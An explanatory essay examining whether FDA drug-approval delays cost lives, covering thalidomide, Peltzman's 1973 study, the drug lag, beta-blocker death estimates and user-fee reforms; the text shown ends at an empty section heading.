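# Does regulatory delay kill? Drug approval, genetically modified crops, DDT and the case for caution about AI

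## What does the argument claim, and what would show it to be true?

In the United States, a company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. This is called premarket approval, and many governments also require some form of it for genetically modified crops and pesticides. It is meant to keep dangerous or useless products away from the public. But for half a century critics have argued that the delay kills people, because patients die of diseases that a product under review could have treated. They have made the same charge against opponents of Golden Rice, a rice engineered to supply vitamin A, and against limits on DDT, an insecticide used on the mosquitoes that carry malaria. By 2026 critics had extended the argument to artificial intelligence. *The Hidden Impact of Government Delays* (2026), from the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE),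 a free-market group, starts from a dispute inside the Trump administration over AI rules and treats it as another case of harm that nobody sees.

Many of these restrictions rest on the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a threat of serious harm justifies restriction before anyone has proved the harm. Critics use the phrase "invisible graveyard" for people who died because a beneficial technology was delayed or blocked, and whose deaths nobody traced to the delay. Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, was using the phrase by August 2015. He wrote in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) that when the FDA approves a bad drug, newspapers tell the victims' stories, but when it fails to approve a good one, "the bodies are buried in an invisible graveyard". Another economist, Walter Williams, defined the term in a 2018 newspaper column that The Daily Signal carried.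 In January 2021, when the FDA was under attack over Covid-19 tests, Tabarrok wrote in *The Invisible Graveyard is Invisible No More* that a view once confined to a few people, mostly libertarians, had become almost conventional. *The Invisible Graveyard*, from the newsletter Risk & Progress, has since extended the phrase from drugs to precaution in general.

The idea predates its name. Around 1990, Sam Kazman summed it up with a question in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*: if a newly approved drug will start saving lives tomorrow, how many people died yesterday waiting for it?

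Written out in full, the argument has seven steps.

1. A delayed technology would have saved lives.
2. The regulator's caution caused the delay.
3. So people died who would otherwise have lived.
4. Their deaths matter as much as deaths from a product that a regulator let through too soon.
5. Their deaths outweigh the deaths and injuries that the caution prevented.
6. The regulator could have done better with what it knew at the time.
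7. So the regulator should have been less cautious.

Short versions of the argument often skip the steps between the third and the seventh. The fourth step is a moral premise that not everyone accepts. When the economics site Econlib ran a version of the argument in December 2024, one reader replied that it is invalid to compare "statistical lives", which come from a model, with children whom a drug really maimed. I think most people would agree on reflection that this objection fails, because it would also rule out counting the benefits of regulation. The children who were born healthy because a regulator kept a bad drug off the market can't be named, so they are statistical lives too, like the patients who died waiting for a good drug.

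Steps five and six are harder to establish. No list of delayed drugs can settle them, because they require a comparison with what the caution prevented. Regulators have always cited thalidomide for that comparison.

### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. It also relieved morning sickness, so doctors gave it to pregnant women. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015), the drug reached 46 countries and caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, many of them born with hands attached almost directly to the shoulder. The embryo is vulnerable only from about day 20 to day 36 after fertilisation, when many women do not yet know they are pregnant. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* puts the number of affected children in West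 Germany, which had no effective drug law, at about 5,000.

The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell the drug in the United States in September 1960. The file went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA a month earlier. In a memoir quoted by WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024), she described herself as "the newest person there and pretty green". Under the 1938 law then in force, a company had to show only that a drug was safe, and could start selling it if the FDA did not act within 60 days. Reviewers could delay an application by asking for more data, and Kelsey did so repeatedly. She found the safety evidence thin, and she worried about nerve damage, which a Scottish doctor had reported in the *British Medical Journal* at the end of December 1960. In May 1961 she wrote to Merrell that it seemed to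 have known about the evidence of nerve damage without disclosing it. The link to birth defects became public that November, and German sales stopped. Merrell withdrew its application four months later (Discover, *The Heroine of the FDA*).

The country did not escape entirely. Merrell had already given the drug to about 1,200 American doctors for what it called clinical trials. Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us* reports that, by the FDA's August 1962 count, nearly 20,000 patients had taken it, 624 of them while pregnant. The official count of injured babies stopped at 17, and about half of those cases involved pills from abroad. Jennifer Vanderbes, who wrote a book on the affair, has found about 100 American survivors still alive. *The U.S. has more thalidomide survivors than the government admits* (Weingartner, 2026) reported in September 2026 that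 they were still seeking recognition.

Congress responded in October 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. The FDA's anniversary account, *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012), lists the changes. Companies now had to prove through adequate and well-controlled studies that a drug was effective as well as safe. They could no longer sell a drug just because the FDA had not objected to it. They had to wait for the agency's approval, and it had 180 days to decide. People in drug trials had to give informed consent.

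Critics argue that the 1962 law was a poor response to the thalidomide disaster. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, in an article excerpted at Econlib, point out that thalidomide worked as its makers promised but was unsafe. The 1938 law already let the FDA reject unsafe drugs, so a new test of efficacy would have done little to prevent the harm. They call the 1962 law a second and larger disaster because it made drugs slower and more expensive to develop. They have a point on efficacy. Senator Estes Kefauver began his hearings in 1959 with drug prices and advertising in mind, and the thalidomide disaster gave him the chance to pass his bill. But most of the known American exposure came through Merrell's trial, which Tantibanchachai, in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, describes as unregulated, and the new rules on trials addressed that problem. More than a third of the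 doctors the FDA interviewed had not gone back to the patients they had given the drug to. Judging the 1962 law therefore requires separating the proof of efficacy, which took years, from the consent forms and record-keeping.

### Two kinds of mistake

A regulator can let through a product that does more harm than good, which is a wrongful approval, or hold back one that does more good than harm, which is a wrongful delay. Economists often borrow the statisticians' names for them, Type I and Type II errors. Kazman holds that the two are equally serious for public health, since both cost lives. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, from a website that Tabarrok and the economist Daniel Klein set up, goes further and suggests that wrongful delay may be worse. A bad drug on the market produces injured patients, complaints and lawsuits, so the mistake tends to correct itself. A good drug off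 the market produces nothing that anyone would notice. (The same difference, critics say, gives officials a reason to prefer delay.)

The contrast between the visible victims of wrongful approval and the invisible victims of delay is real but overdrawn, because victims of wrongful approval can also go unnoticed. Thalidomide caused a rare deformity that doctors could recognise at birth, an unusually clear sign of harm, yet it stayed on sale for four years. Even then, many of its American victims went uncounted. One of them, Jean Grover, was born in Cincinnati in 1962 to a mother who thought her doctor had given her vitamins. Grover told Scientific American that she did not learn the truth until her fifties. A drug that doesn't work leaves no such sign. The patient dies of the disease, as the doctor expected, and nobody suspects that another treatment would have done better.

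Correction also depends on someone running the study. The FDA lets companies finish some safety and efficacy studies after a product goes on sale, and Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found many of them behind schedule or overdue. One possible reason, according to an Econlib commenter who knows the drug business, is that patients have little incentive to enter a trial and risk getting a placebo when they can get the drug from a pharmacy.

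### Counting the deaths

To find out whether a given delay killed people, and how many, one needs a sum like this:

*deaths from delay = (years of delay caused by regulation × deaths prevented per year at realistic uptake) − harms the delay avoided*

Kazman's best-known figure illustrates the first half of the argument. Misoprostol prevents the stomach ulcers that aspirin and similar painkillers can cause. The FDA put deaths from such ulcers at 10,000 to 20,000 a year, the drug was reported to be 94 percent effective, and the agency took nine and a half months to review it. Multiplying these numbers gives about 7,400 to 14,900 deaths, which Kazman states as 8,000 to 15,000. Henderson, in a passage reprinted by Econlib (2017), gives the figure as 8,000 to 15,000 lives a *year*, although it was calculated for the whole review. Henderson also notes that some countries had the drug as early as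 1985, so a reader could multiply the mistaken annual rate by a much longer delay.

The formula covers only products that existed. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* distinguishes people who die waiting for a drug to be approved from people who go without a drug because the cost of testing stopped a company from developing it. The second group could be larger, but there is no product to examine, so researchers have to estimate its size by comparing the number of new drugs before and after a change in the law.

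For products that did exist, each term of the formula can go wrong in its own way, and that yields six tests.

A delay can begin only once the product is ready to sell, with a known dose and a factory able to make it. Kazman counts the delay from when the company files its application, which is fair because by then the company itself thinks its case is complete. Williams, in Creators' *FDA Policies Kill*, starts much earlier. The FDA said that its first approval of a beta blocker for heart patients, in 1981, might save up to 17,000 lives a year. Williams applies that figure back to the mid-1970s, when the drugs were widely used in Europe, and arrives at as many as 100,000 deaths. That is about six years at the highest rate, with no allowance for what anyone knew when those years began.

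Delaying a drug causes deaths only if the drug works, and many drugs that doctors trusted did not. The FDA went back over products approved before 1962 on safety alone, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 out of 3,443 ineffective. In 2021 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, quoted at Econlib, said that for some twenty years infants with short bowel syndrome died or suffered brain damage because the FDA had not approved fish oil in their intravenous food. The commenter on drug trials read up on the case and said he would bet that a large randomised trial would find no benefit. He offered no data and hoped he was wrong, but if he was right, the delay caused no deaths.

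Kazman's estimate of 8,000 to 15,000 deaths assumes that every patient who could benefit from misoprostol would have taken it. He admits that the drug might never reach all of them and that it did not spread widely in its first months. But he argues that a delay pushes back the whole course of adoption, so whatever level of use the drug reaches later, it would have reached nine and a half months sooner. This reasoning is better than it may look. Suppose a drug takes five years to reach full use and something better replaces it at a fixed date. A two-year delay then removes the last two years of use, when most patients who will ever take the drug are taking it, rather than the first two, when few are. Slow early adoption therefore does not reduce the death toll much, but low eventual use does. If only a third of patients ever take the drug, the toll is a third of Kazman's figure.

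A delayed drug should be compared with the next best treatment, because patients usually have one. Kazman calculates that a two-year review of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack, led to 22,000 deaths. His figures are 700,000 hospital patients a year, a 9 percent death rate, and a drug that cut deaths by 18 percent. He also condemns the FDA for holding back TPA, a newer clot-dissolver, but he mentions in a footnote a 1990 study in which the older drug did as well. Patients needed only one of the two, so the deaths from the two delays cannot simply be added together.

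The hardest thing to establish is often whether regulation delayed the product. Misoprostol was on sale abroad from 1985, but the American review began only in 1988. Trials that the FDA demanded took up some of that time, and the company's own plans may have taken up some too. Kazman grants that much testing would happen without any regulator. Alan Goldhammer, who worked on drug regulation for the industry, argued at Econlib that insurers want proof that a drug works before they pay for it. If so, there would still be a wait even if the FDA's requirement were abolished. Regulation is responsible only for the delay beyond what doctors, insurers and courts would have insisted on anyway.

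The last test is how much harm the caution prevented, which can be roughly estimated for thalidomide. Canada, with about a tenth of the American population, allowed the drug, and Health Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026) reports that the government supports 133 survivors. At the same rate, the United States would have about 1,300 survivors today, rather than the hundred or so whom Vanderbes found. West German figures give a higher estimate. The drug injured 5,000 children there over four years, in a population less than a third of America's, so one year of American sales, roughly what Kelsey prevented, might have injured 4,000. Both estimates are crude, since Germans could buy the drug without a prescription and sales take time to build. They suggest that her refusal spared between one thousand and a few thousand children. The refusal may also have done some harm, because the makers offered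 thalidomide as a safer alternative to barbiturates, sedatives on which people can fatally overdose.

Most of the children harmed by thalidomide survived with severe disabilities, so a count of deaths leaves them out. Analysts therefore often convert deaths and injuries to a common unit. A life-year is one year of life gained or lost by one person, and a disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, is one year of healthy life lost to early death or disability. The choice of unit can change the answer. A drug that gives 1,000 eighty-year-olds one more year each saves 1,000 life-years, while the death of one child can mean the loss of seventy.

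### How 100,000 deaths become 9,000

An invented case shows how much the tests can matter. A heart drug goes on sale in Europe, and the FDA approves it ten years later, announcing that the drug will save 10,000 lives a year. A columnist multiplies 10,000 by ten and writes that the agency killed 100,000 people.

| Test | What turns out to be true | Years of delay | Deaths prevented per year | Running total |
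|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the headline) | | 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Was it ready? | For two years the company could not make enough to sell in America | 8 | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| Did it work? | Larger trials find three quarters of the benefit first reported | 8 | 7,500 | 60,000 |
| Would people have used it? | Six in ten suitable patients end up taking it | 8 | 4,500 | 36,000 |
| What substitutes existed? | An older drug already gave them a third of the benefit | 8 | 3,000 | 24,000 |
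| Was regulation the cause? | The company waited four years, for its own reasons, to apply | 4 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| What harm did caution prevent? | The extra trials exposed a liver reaction that would have killed 750 people a year | 4 | 3,000 | 9,000 |

None of the corrections is unreasonable, but together they remove 91 percent of the headline figure. That still leaves 9,000 deaths, about three times the toll of the attacks of September 11, 2001, and a critic who had claimed 9,000 would have been right. The tests can also raise an estimate, for instance if the drug works better in later trials than in the early ones. A change in one input could also eliminate the net toll, as would have happened here if the liver reaction had killed 3,000 people a year instead of 750.

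The 12,000 in the sixth row of figures is a gross count of the deaths that earlier approval would have prevented, while the 9,000 is a net count that subtracts the deaths it would have caused. Some published numbers also include deaths that earlier approval might not have prevented. In December 2020, for example, Tabarrok tweeted that 14,696 Americans had died of Covid-19 since Pfizer applied for authorisation of its vaccine. That figure includes everyone who died in those weeks, whether or not a dose could have reached them in time.

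### One decision or a whole rule

We can learn little about step seven from even a sound net count for one drug, because regulators do not know in advance which drugs are good. Suppose a rule holds ten drugs back for a year of extra tests. Seven turn out to be useless. Two would each have saved 2,000 lives during the year, and one would have killed 3,000 people before anybody noticed, but the tests catch it. A critic who looks only at the two good drugs counts 4,000 deaths from the delay. Over all ten drugs, the rule causes a net 1,000 deaths. If the dangerous drug would have killed 5,000 people, the rule prevents a net 1,000 deaths, even though delaying the two good drugs still causes 4,000. If the tests catch such a dangerous drug only half the time, the rule again causes more deaths than it prevents, on average.

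Critics know this, and the stronger ones argue about the rule. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* accepts that quicker approval might cause hundreds of extra deaths but says it would still be worthwhile if it saved thousands. An essay from the Hoover Institution makes the boldest claim of this kind, that the FDA "probably kills more people through delay than it could ever save". Proving that would require accounting for every drug the agency delayed, every drug it kept off the market, and every bad drug that companies never submitted because they expected a refusal. The drugs in the last group are as hard to identify as the people who died because of delay.

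Judging a rule also requires comparing it with another rule. Kazman wanted to replace the FDA's veto with a certificate, so that doctors could prescribe unapproved drugs with a clear warning on the label. That would cut the delay to almost nothing for patients willing to take the risk, but it would remove most of the protection against drugs like thalidomide, whose danger no label mentioned. A faster review of the same evidence would save less time but keep much more of that protection. Figures that support one of these reforms may not support the other.

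The same discipline applies to the FDA's defenders. Kelsey did not know that thalidomide deformed children. Vargesson writes that she had concerns about its use in pregnancy, but her dispute with Merrell was over nerve damage and poor data. If the drug had been harmless to embryos, her refusal would have looked like a year of needless delay over a sedative. She applied a standard of evidence that the application failed to meet. Whether that standard was good depends on how it worked across all the other applications the agency received, including those for drugs that would have saved lives.

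## Did slow drug approval cost American lives in the 1960s and 1970s?

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the Chicago-school economist Sam Peltzman tried to work out whether the 1962 law had done Americans more good than harm. Critics of the FDA still start from this study. Peltzman measured the losses in dollars. Later critics counted deaths instead, and their best-known example is beta-blockers, heart drugs that Europeans could get years before Americans.

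### What Peltzman measured

Peltzman counted new chemical entities, which are drugs built on a molecule that no company has sold before. About 40 a year reached the American market before the law and about 16 a year after it. To isolate the law's effect, he estimated how many would have appeared without it, assuming that companies introduce more drugs when demand for medicine is growing. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to fit an equation that predicted the number of new drugs from earlier changes in demand, measured by things such as the number of prescriptions outside hospitals and spending on doctors. For the years after 1962, the equation predicted far more new drugs than companies introduced, and Peltzman attributed the entire shortfall to the law.

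He put a price on the missing drugs by using consumer surplus, which is the difference between what buyers would have paid for something and what they did pay. If a patient would pay $10 for a drug that costs $6, the surplus is $4. When the drug never appears, the patient loses that $4 but keeps the other $6 to spend on something else. For a whole market in which demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the sum is:

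*consumer surplus = ½ × quantity sold × (highest price anyone would pay − actual price)*

Peltzman also used demand to test whether the country had needed the law. He reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors into prescribing useless new drugs, doctors would eventually have found out and demand for those drugs would have dropped. He found little difference between demand just after launch and demand four years later. He concluded that Americans had wasted little on ineffective drugs before 1962, so the law saved them only about $100 million a year. He estimated that it cost them $300 to $400 million a year in lost surplus, because fewer new drugs appeared and doctors heard less about the ones that did. Weaker competition added about $50 million to the loss by raising the price of existing drugs. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on Americans' drug spending.

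He was much more tentative about deaths. The political scientist David Seidman writes in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that Peltzman thought the safest conclusion was that the law had so far neither prevented significant harm nor held up any extraordinary advance. Peltzman did suggest that Americans would gain by accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide in return for faster breakthroughs. But he supported this with hypothetical cases, such as the 13,000 deaths that would have followed if the first modern tuberculosis drugs had arrived two years late. Those drugs reached patients long before the 1962 law.

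### How much of the fall did the law cause?

Senator Gaylord Nelson held hearings on Peltzman's findings in early 1973, and FDA officials told him that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962. Peltzman had already allowed for this by showing that the relationship between demand and new drugs changed once the law took effect. A more serious problem is that he blamed the law for everything his equation failed to predict. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies as well as Congress. Stanley Lebergott, another economist at the hearings, argued that risky drug development would have shrunk even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing for the next couple of years". Safety testing was also becoming more sophisticated and expensive, and some scientists thought that the discoveries of the 1950s had used up the easy targets. New drugs also became rarer in Britain, France and Germany,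 which did not have the American law.

*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain to separate these causes. A shortage of good ideas or a fear of another thalidomide should have hit British companies about as hard as American ones, but Britain did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. The paper compared how many new drugs each country's laboratories discovered and brought to market for a given amount of research spending. The table sets that figure at 100 for each country in 1966–70.

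| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 |
| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 |

Output fell about sixfold in America and threefold in Britain. If the threefold fall reflects causes common to both countries, the law accounts for the remaining factor of two. In their fuller statistical models, Grabowski and colleagues found that regulation had multiplied the cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3. They regarded this as a low estimate because Britain had also tightened its rules in 1963. The comparison relies on only two years of British data from before the American law, and it counts as regulation anything else that affected only American companies. It is still better evidence than Peltzman's forecast, and it suggests that the law reduced the flow of new drugs but that he was wrong to blame it for the whole fall.

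Critics also disputed how Peltzman valued the drugs. Nelson told him that doctors often prescribed drugs that experts thought they should rarely use, so sales were no guide to medical worth. Dale Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, raised a similar objection, although he wanted to end the FDA's veto over new drugs. He pointed out that worthless patent medicines had once sold extremely well. A useless drug that doctors kept prescribing for four years would count as good under Peltzman's test.

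In partial answer, Peltzman found that hospitals, state welfare programmes and the American Medical Association rated fewer than 10 percent of new drugs ineffective, both before and after 1962. The FDA's review of older products rejected about 30 percent, but part of the gap may arise because the FDA reviewed all kinds of products and Peltzman counted only new molecules. The share of drug sales that went to recent introductions also fell, from 20 percent in 1961 to 5.5 percent in 1971, about as steeply as the number of new drugs. That would be surprising if the country had lost mainly unimportant drugs, as the FDA argued.

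### The drug lag

At the 1973 hearings Nelson demanded that Peltzman name one significant drug that the British had and Americans lacked. Peltzman replied that he was no pharmacologist, though he mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, had gone through nine areas of medicine and listed every new drug that reached either country from 1962 to 1971. Wardell and Lasagna reported in *Regulation and Drug Development* (1975) that 82 drugs were on sale in both countries by the end of 1971. Britain had got 43 of them first, by an average of 2.8 years, and the United States 25, by an average of 2.4 years. Another 77 drugs were on sale only in Britain and 21 only in America. This difference became known as the drug lag.

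Wardell and Lasagna also looked at what the missing drugs did, since having more drugs does not necessarily mean fewer deaths. Many offered comfort, convenience or an alternative for patients who could not tolerate the usual treatment. For sleeping pills, they estimated how many deaths the delay had caused. Britain approved a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative that is rarely fatal in overdose, five years before the FDA approved one for sleep. In those five years at least 3,700 Americans died of accidental poisoning by sedatives and sleeping pills. The new drug had taken a third of the market in New Zealand by 1971, so they estimated that a third of the American deaths, or about 1,200, were preventable. This is more careful than most such estimates because it uses a market share that the drug had reached in a real country. But American doctors could already legally prescribe Valium, another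 benzodiazepine, for sleep, although it lacked the FDA's approval for that use and the advertising that would have followed.

In 1973 an FDA official testified that Americans could get treatment as safe and effective as anyone in the world. The next year Richard Crout, who ran the FDA's Bureau of Drugs, told another hearing that the agency "would modify that statement today" and conceded that some foreign drugs offered gains in safety and effectiveness. FDA staff told Seidman that a single official, who believed there were generally enough drugs on the market already, had been able to block heart drugs. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drug between 1968 and 1972. Its managers began to clear the bottleneck in 1970, and Wardell himself testified in 1974 that the agency had improved markedly. If the staff's account is right, patients waited during those years partly because of one official's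 opinion, and the FDA could have shortened the wait without any change in the law or in its standard of evidence.

The FDA sometimes delayed research as well as approval. Wardell's *More Regulation or Better Therapies?* (1979) says that in 1969 an FDA reviewer prevented Squibb from testing whether aspirin could save people who had already had one heart attack. A government trial that began five years later and ended in 1980 showed no reduction in deaths, and the benefit became clear only after researchers pooled several trials. Aspirin does save such patients, so the delay may well have led to avoidable deaths, but a trial in 1969 might not have revealed the benefit.

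Donald Kennedy, the FDA's commissioner, answered the critics in 1978 with "A Calm Look at 'Drug Lag'" in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. He noted that the decline in new drugs had started before the law took effect and had happened abroad too. He also defended the delay in approving beta-blockers, some of which were suspected of causing tumours in animals. He argued that by requiring long-term animal studies first, the FDA had "spared patients in the US a potentially dangerous kind of exposure". Kazman's article for the Competitive Enterprise Institute presents Kennedy's argument alongside Wardell's reply in the same journal. Wardell wrote that practolol could be saving 10,000 American lives a year, and that Kennedy was taking credit for protecting people from such advances.

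### The beta-blockers

Beta-blockers slow the heart and reduce its need for oxygen by blocking the effects of adrenaline. Propranolol, the first to come into wide use, reached American patients in 1968, three years after British ones. The FDA at first approved it only for irregular heartbeats and a few rarer conditions. The agency did not approve it for angina, chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart, until 1973, and had still not approved it for high blood pressure in 1975, though these were the drug's main uses elsewhere. The FDA also halted large trials of all the other beta-blockers for a time because of suspected tumours in one strain of mouse.

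The claims about deaths concern another use, preventing a second heart attack in people who have survived a first. Wardell estimated that practolol would save "at least 10,000 lives a year" if doctors used it optimally in these patients. On 2 November 1981 the *Wall Street Journal* ran an editorial headlined "100,000 Killed", and the FDA's commissioner, Arthur Hayes, replied in a letter. Walter Williams later estimated a similar total. Ten thousand lives a year over the "ten year delay" that Kazman describes, from 1967 to 1976, would also come to 100,000.

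Kazman's starting date of 1967 is far too early, because no trial had yet shown that beta-blockers prevent deaths after a heart attack. Wardell dated the first clinical evidence to 1974. The first large trial, which tested practolol in more than 3,000 patients, appeared in 1975. Sweden approved another beta-blocker, alprenolol, for this use in about 1976. In April 1981, Norwegian researchers published a trial of timolol in 1,884 heart attack survivors. Over an average of 17 months, 152 of the 939 patients on placebo died, compared with 98 of the 945 on timolol. The FDA approved timolol for this use seven months later. That was fast for the time, since reviews in the late 1970s took an average of 34 months.

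Practolol is a poor example to support the case that slow approval cost American lives. It scarred some patients' eyes, blinded a few and caused severe rashes. Doctors in Britain recognised the pattern only after patients there had taken the drug for a combined 250,000 years. Gieringer lists about 1,000 injury claims, 100 of them severe. The United States had nearly four times as many people as Britain, so use at the same rate there might have led to about 4,000 claims, 400 of them severe. In *Testing times*, Abraham and Davis (2006) call practolol Britain's first drug disaster after thalidomide. They argue that British regulators knowingly let drugs onto the market despite doubts about their safety, were slow to warn doctors, and wanted certainty before they withdrew anything.

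Even so, Wardell's view that practolol did more good than harm is defensible for heart attack survivors. In the Norwegian trial, timolol prevented about four deaths for every 100 patients who took it for a year. If practolol had worked equally well and heart attack survivors had accounted for all 250,000 patient-years of use, it would have prevented about 10,000 deaths, ten times the number of injury claims. But doctors prescribed most of it for other conditions, such as angina and high blood pressure, for which it prevented fewer deaths, if any. And once other beta-blockers gave the same protection without the injuries, heart attack survivors no longer needed practolol.

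The suspected cancer risk mattered much more to someone with mild high blood pressure, who might take a beta-blocker for thirty years, than to a heart attack survivor, who in the Norwegian trial had roughly a one in ten chance of dying within a year without one. A regulator could have required the animal studies only for long-term uses and let trials in heart attack patients go ahead. Patients have since taken beta-blockers for decades without the cancers that Kennedy feared.

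The death toll depends mostly on when the delay began. Gieringer quotes an FDA estimate that timolol would save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year, well below the 17,000 that Williams used. The table applies the FDA range to each possible start date and ends every delay in November 1981. Its last column assumes that only 45 percent of heart attack survivors would have taken a beta-blocker, because surveys found that treatment was controlling high blood pressure in about 45 percent of patients with the condition more than a decade after good drugs appeared.

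| Start of the delay | Length | Deaths if all suitable patients took it | Deaths if 45 percent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974, first clinical evidence | 7 years | 45,500–70,000 | 20,000–32,000 |
| 1975, practolol trial | 6 years | 39,000–60,000 | 18,000–27,000 |
| 1976, Swedish approval of alprenolol | 5 years | 32,500–50,000 | 15,000–23,000 |
| April 1981, timolol trial | 7 months | 3,800–5,800 | 1,700–2,600 |

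No row in the table reaches 100,000. The fairest starting date seems to be 1976, because by then a regulator that Wardell himself called stringent had looked at the evidence and acted. In 1974 or 1975, the FDA would have had to act on early results, or on a trial of a drug that was injuring people. Starting in 1981 is too lenient on the agency, because it ignores everything that other countries had learned in the meantime.

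The FDA's responsibility for the five-year delay after 1976 is harder to judge. Practolol's maker never applied to sell it in the United States. American doctors already had propranolol and could legally have given it to heart attack survivors, but most were reluctant to use a drug for a purpose the FDA had not approved. American researchers were also unsure whether propranolol would help these patients. In 1978 the government began a trial that gave half its patients propranolol and half a placebo, which doctors could not have done in good conscience if they had thought the question settled. The government stopped the trial early, in October 1981, because propranolol was cutting deaths by about a quarter.

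But the FDA did add to the wait. In May 1977 its staff proposed that companies should run two American trials of a beta-blocker even where good foreign trials already existed. They also suggested that a company should do at least initial studies in angina, high blood pressure and irregular heartbeat before it could get approval for any one of them. Wardell asked how many Americans would have to die on placebo to prove again what foreign trials had shown. If rules like these account for half of the five-year wait, the toll is about 7,000 to 11,000 deaths, but nobody has measured the true share. So American caution over beta-blockers probably killed thousands of people, and perhaps more than 10,000. The figure of 100,000 depends on counting from before there was good evidence, or on assuming an annual benefit well above the FDA estimate that Gieringer quotes. It also makes no allowance for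 patients who would have gone without the drug anyway.

### Weighing all the drugs together

One class of drugs cannot show whether the whole system cost lives, because the same caution also kept out bad drugs. Gieringer, then a policy consultant at Stanford, tried to weigh both effects. He began with death rates from diseases that new drugs had helped to control, chiefly high blood pressure, stroke, tuberculosis and infections. After consulting medical experts, he estimated that new drugs had cut the annual death rate by 50 to 102 per 100,000 people between 1950 and 1977, or roughly two to four per 100,000 each year. If every drug had come a year late, the death rate each year would have been about two to four per 100,000 higher. In a country of 200 million people, that means 3,700 to 7,600 extra deaths a year, or 37,000 to 76,000 a decade.

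By the early 1980s, the FDA was taking 8 to 19 months to review important drugs. Adjusting for that, Gieringer estimated that delay caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths a decade. The low estimate leaves out tuberculosis because the first good drugs for it predate 1950.

To estimate the harm that regulation prevented, Gieringer listed every drug accident since 1950 with at least 100 deaths or disabling injuries. Three disasters, all mainly outside the United States, dominated the list: thalidomide; clioquinol, a diarrhoea medicine that crippled or blinded thousands of people in Japan; and a concentrated asthma inhaler that killed about 3,500 children in Britain and elsewhere. He thought that stricter review before sale would probably have prevented only the clioquinol disaster. Trials were unlikely to reveal the inhaler's danger, because children died from using it too often. The FDA did keep thalidomide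 off the American market, but he suspected that this was largely luck, since 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to show the birth defects. He estimated that if Americans had suffered at the rate of other developed countries, they would have had about 5,000 more casualties a decade, or 10,000 at worst, most of them injuries rather than deaths.

On these figures, delay did far more harm than it prevented. Gieringer measured the harm of delay against a world with no review at all, but measured its benefits against foreign countries that had their own regulators. Using foreign countries as the baseline for both barely changes his estimate of the harm. A congressional audit had found that four out of five foreign countries approved drugs 6 to 18 months faster than the United States. Putting that gap into his formula gives 18,500 to 114,000 deaths a decade, close to his original range.

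Gieringer admits a bigger weakness. Most of the drugs behind the falling death rates came out before 1962, when the FDA still approved drugs quickly. He estimated how many people would die if later drugs were as valuable as these and arrived late, rather than counting people who died waiting for the earlier drugs. It is doubtful that the later drugs were as valuable, given how sharply the number of new drugs fell even in Britain. He also notes that for years after blood pressure drugs were approved, doctors were slow to use them, until a public campaign in the early 1970s. Approving them earlier might therefore not have brought the benefit forward by the same amount.

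His count of casualties is also incomplete, because it includes only accidents that somebody noticed. It omits patients who died because a doctor chose a useless drug over a useful one, the kind of death the 1962 law was meant to prevent. To offset the low end of Gieringer's range, the law's proof-of-efficacy requirement would have had to prevent about 1,600 such deaths a year. That is fewer than one in every thousand deaths in the country, too few for any statistics of the time to detect. To offset the high end, it would have had to prevent about 11,000 a year, which is much harder to believe.

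## What happened when drug approval was made faster?

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), under which drug companies pay the FDA fees in return for faster reviews of their applications. Because the law sped up reviews without changing the standard of evidence for safety and effectiveness, it is the closest thing there is to an experiment on whether regulatory delay kills. If the critics are right, Americans should have gained more from getting good drugs early than they lost to bad drugs that hurried reviewers approved.

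### Fees and deadlines

In 1993 a company paid $100,000 to apply to sell a new drug, plus yearly fees for each product and factory. By 2004 the application fee had risen to $573,500. In return, the FDA agreed to act on 90 percent of ordinary applications within twelve months, later cut to ten, and on 90 percent of priority applications within six. Priority goes mainly to novel drugs and to drugs for patients with few alternatives. The FDA can meet a deadline by refusing a drug or by listing problems for the company to fix, so approval often comes well after the deadline.

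Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, measured the time from application to final approval.

| Period | Mean, in months | Median, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–86 | 33.6 | 27.1 |
| 1987–92 | 28.2 | 23.8 |
| 1993–97, first user-fee law | 18.6 | 16.2 |
| 1998–2002, renewed law | 16.1 | 12.3 |

The law accounts for only part of the improvement, because approval times were already falling by about 2 percent a year. Philipson and colleagues studied 662 new drugs and adjusted for the type of drug, its priority and the length of its trials. They found that approval times fell by 9 or 10 percent a year under the first law and by about 5 percent a year after that.

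Much of the gain in speed came from hiring more staff. By 2006 user fees provided 42.5 percent of the budget of the FDA's drug centre. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that the centre had used its new staff largely to shorten reviews, and warned that it might lack the resources to spot the dangers of new drugs promptly.

### What was the extra speed worth?

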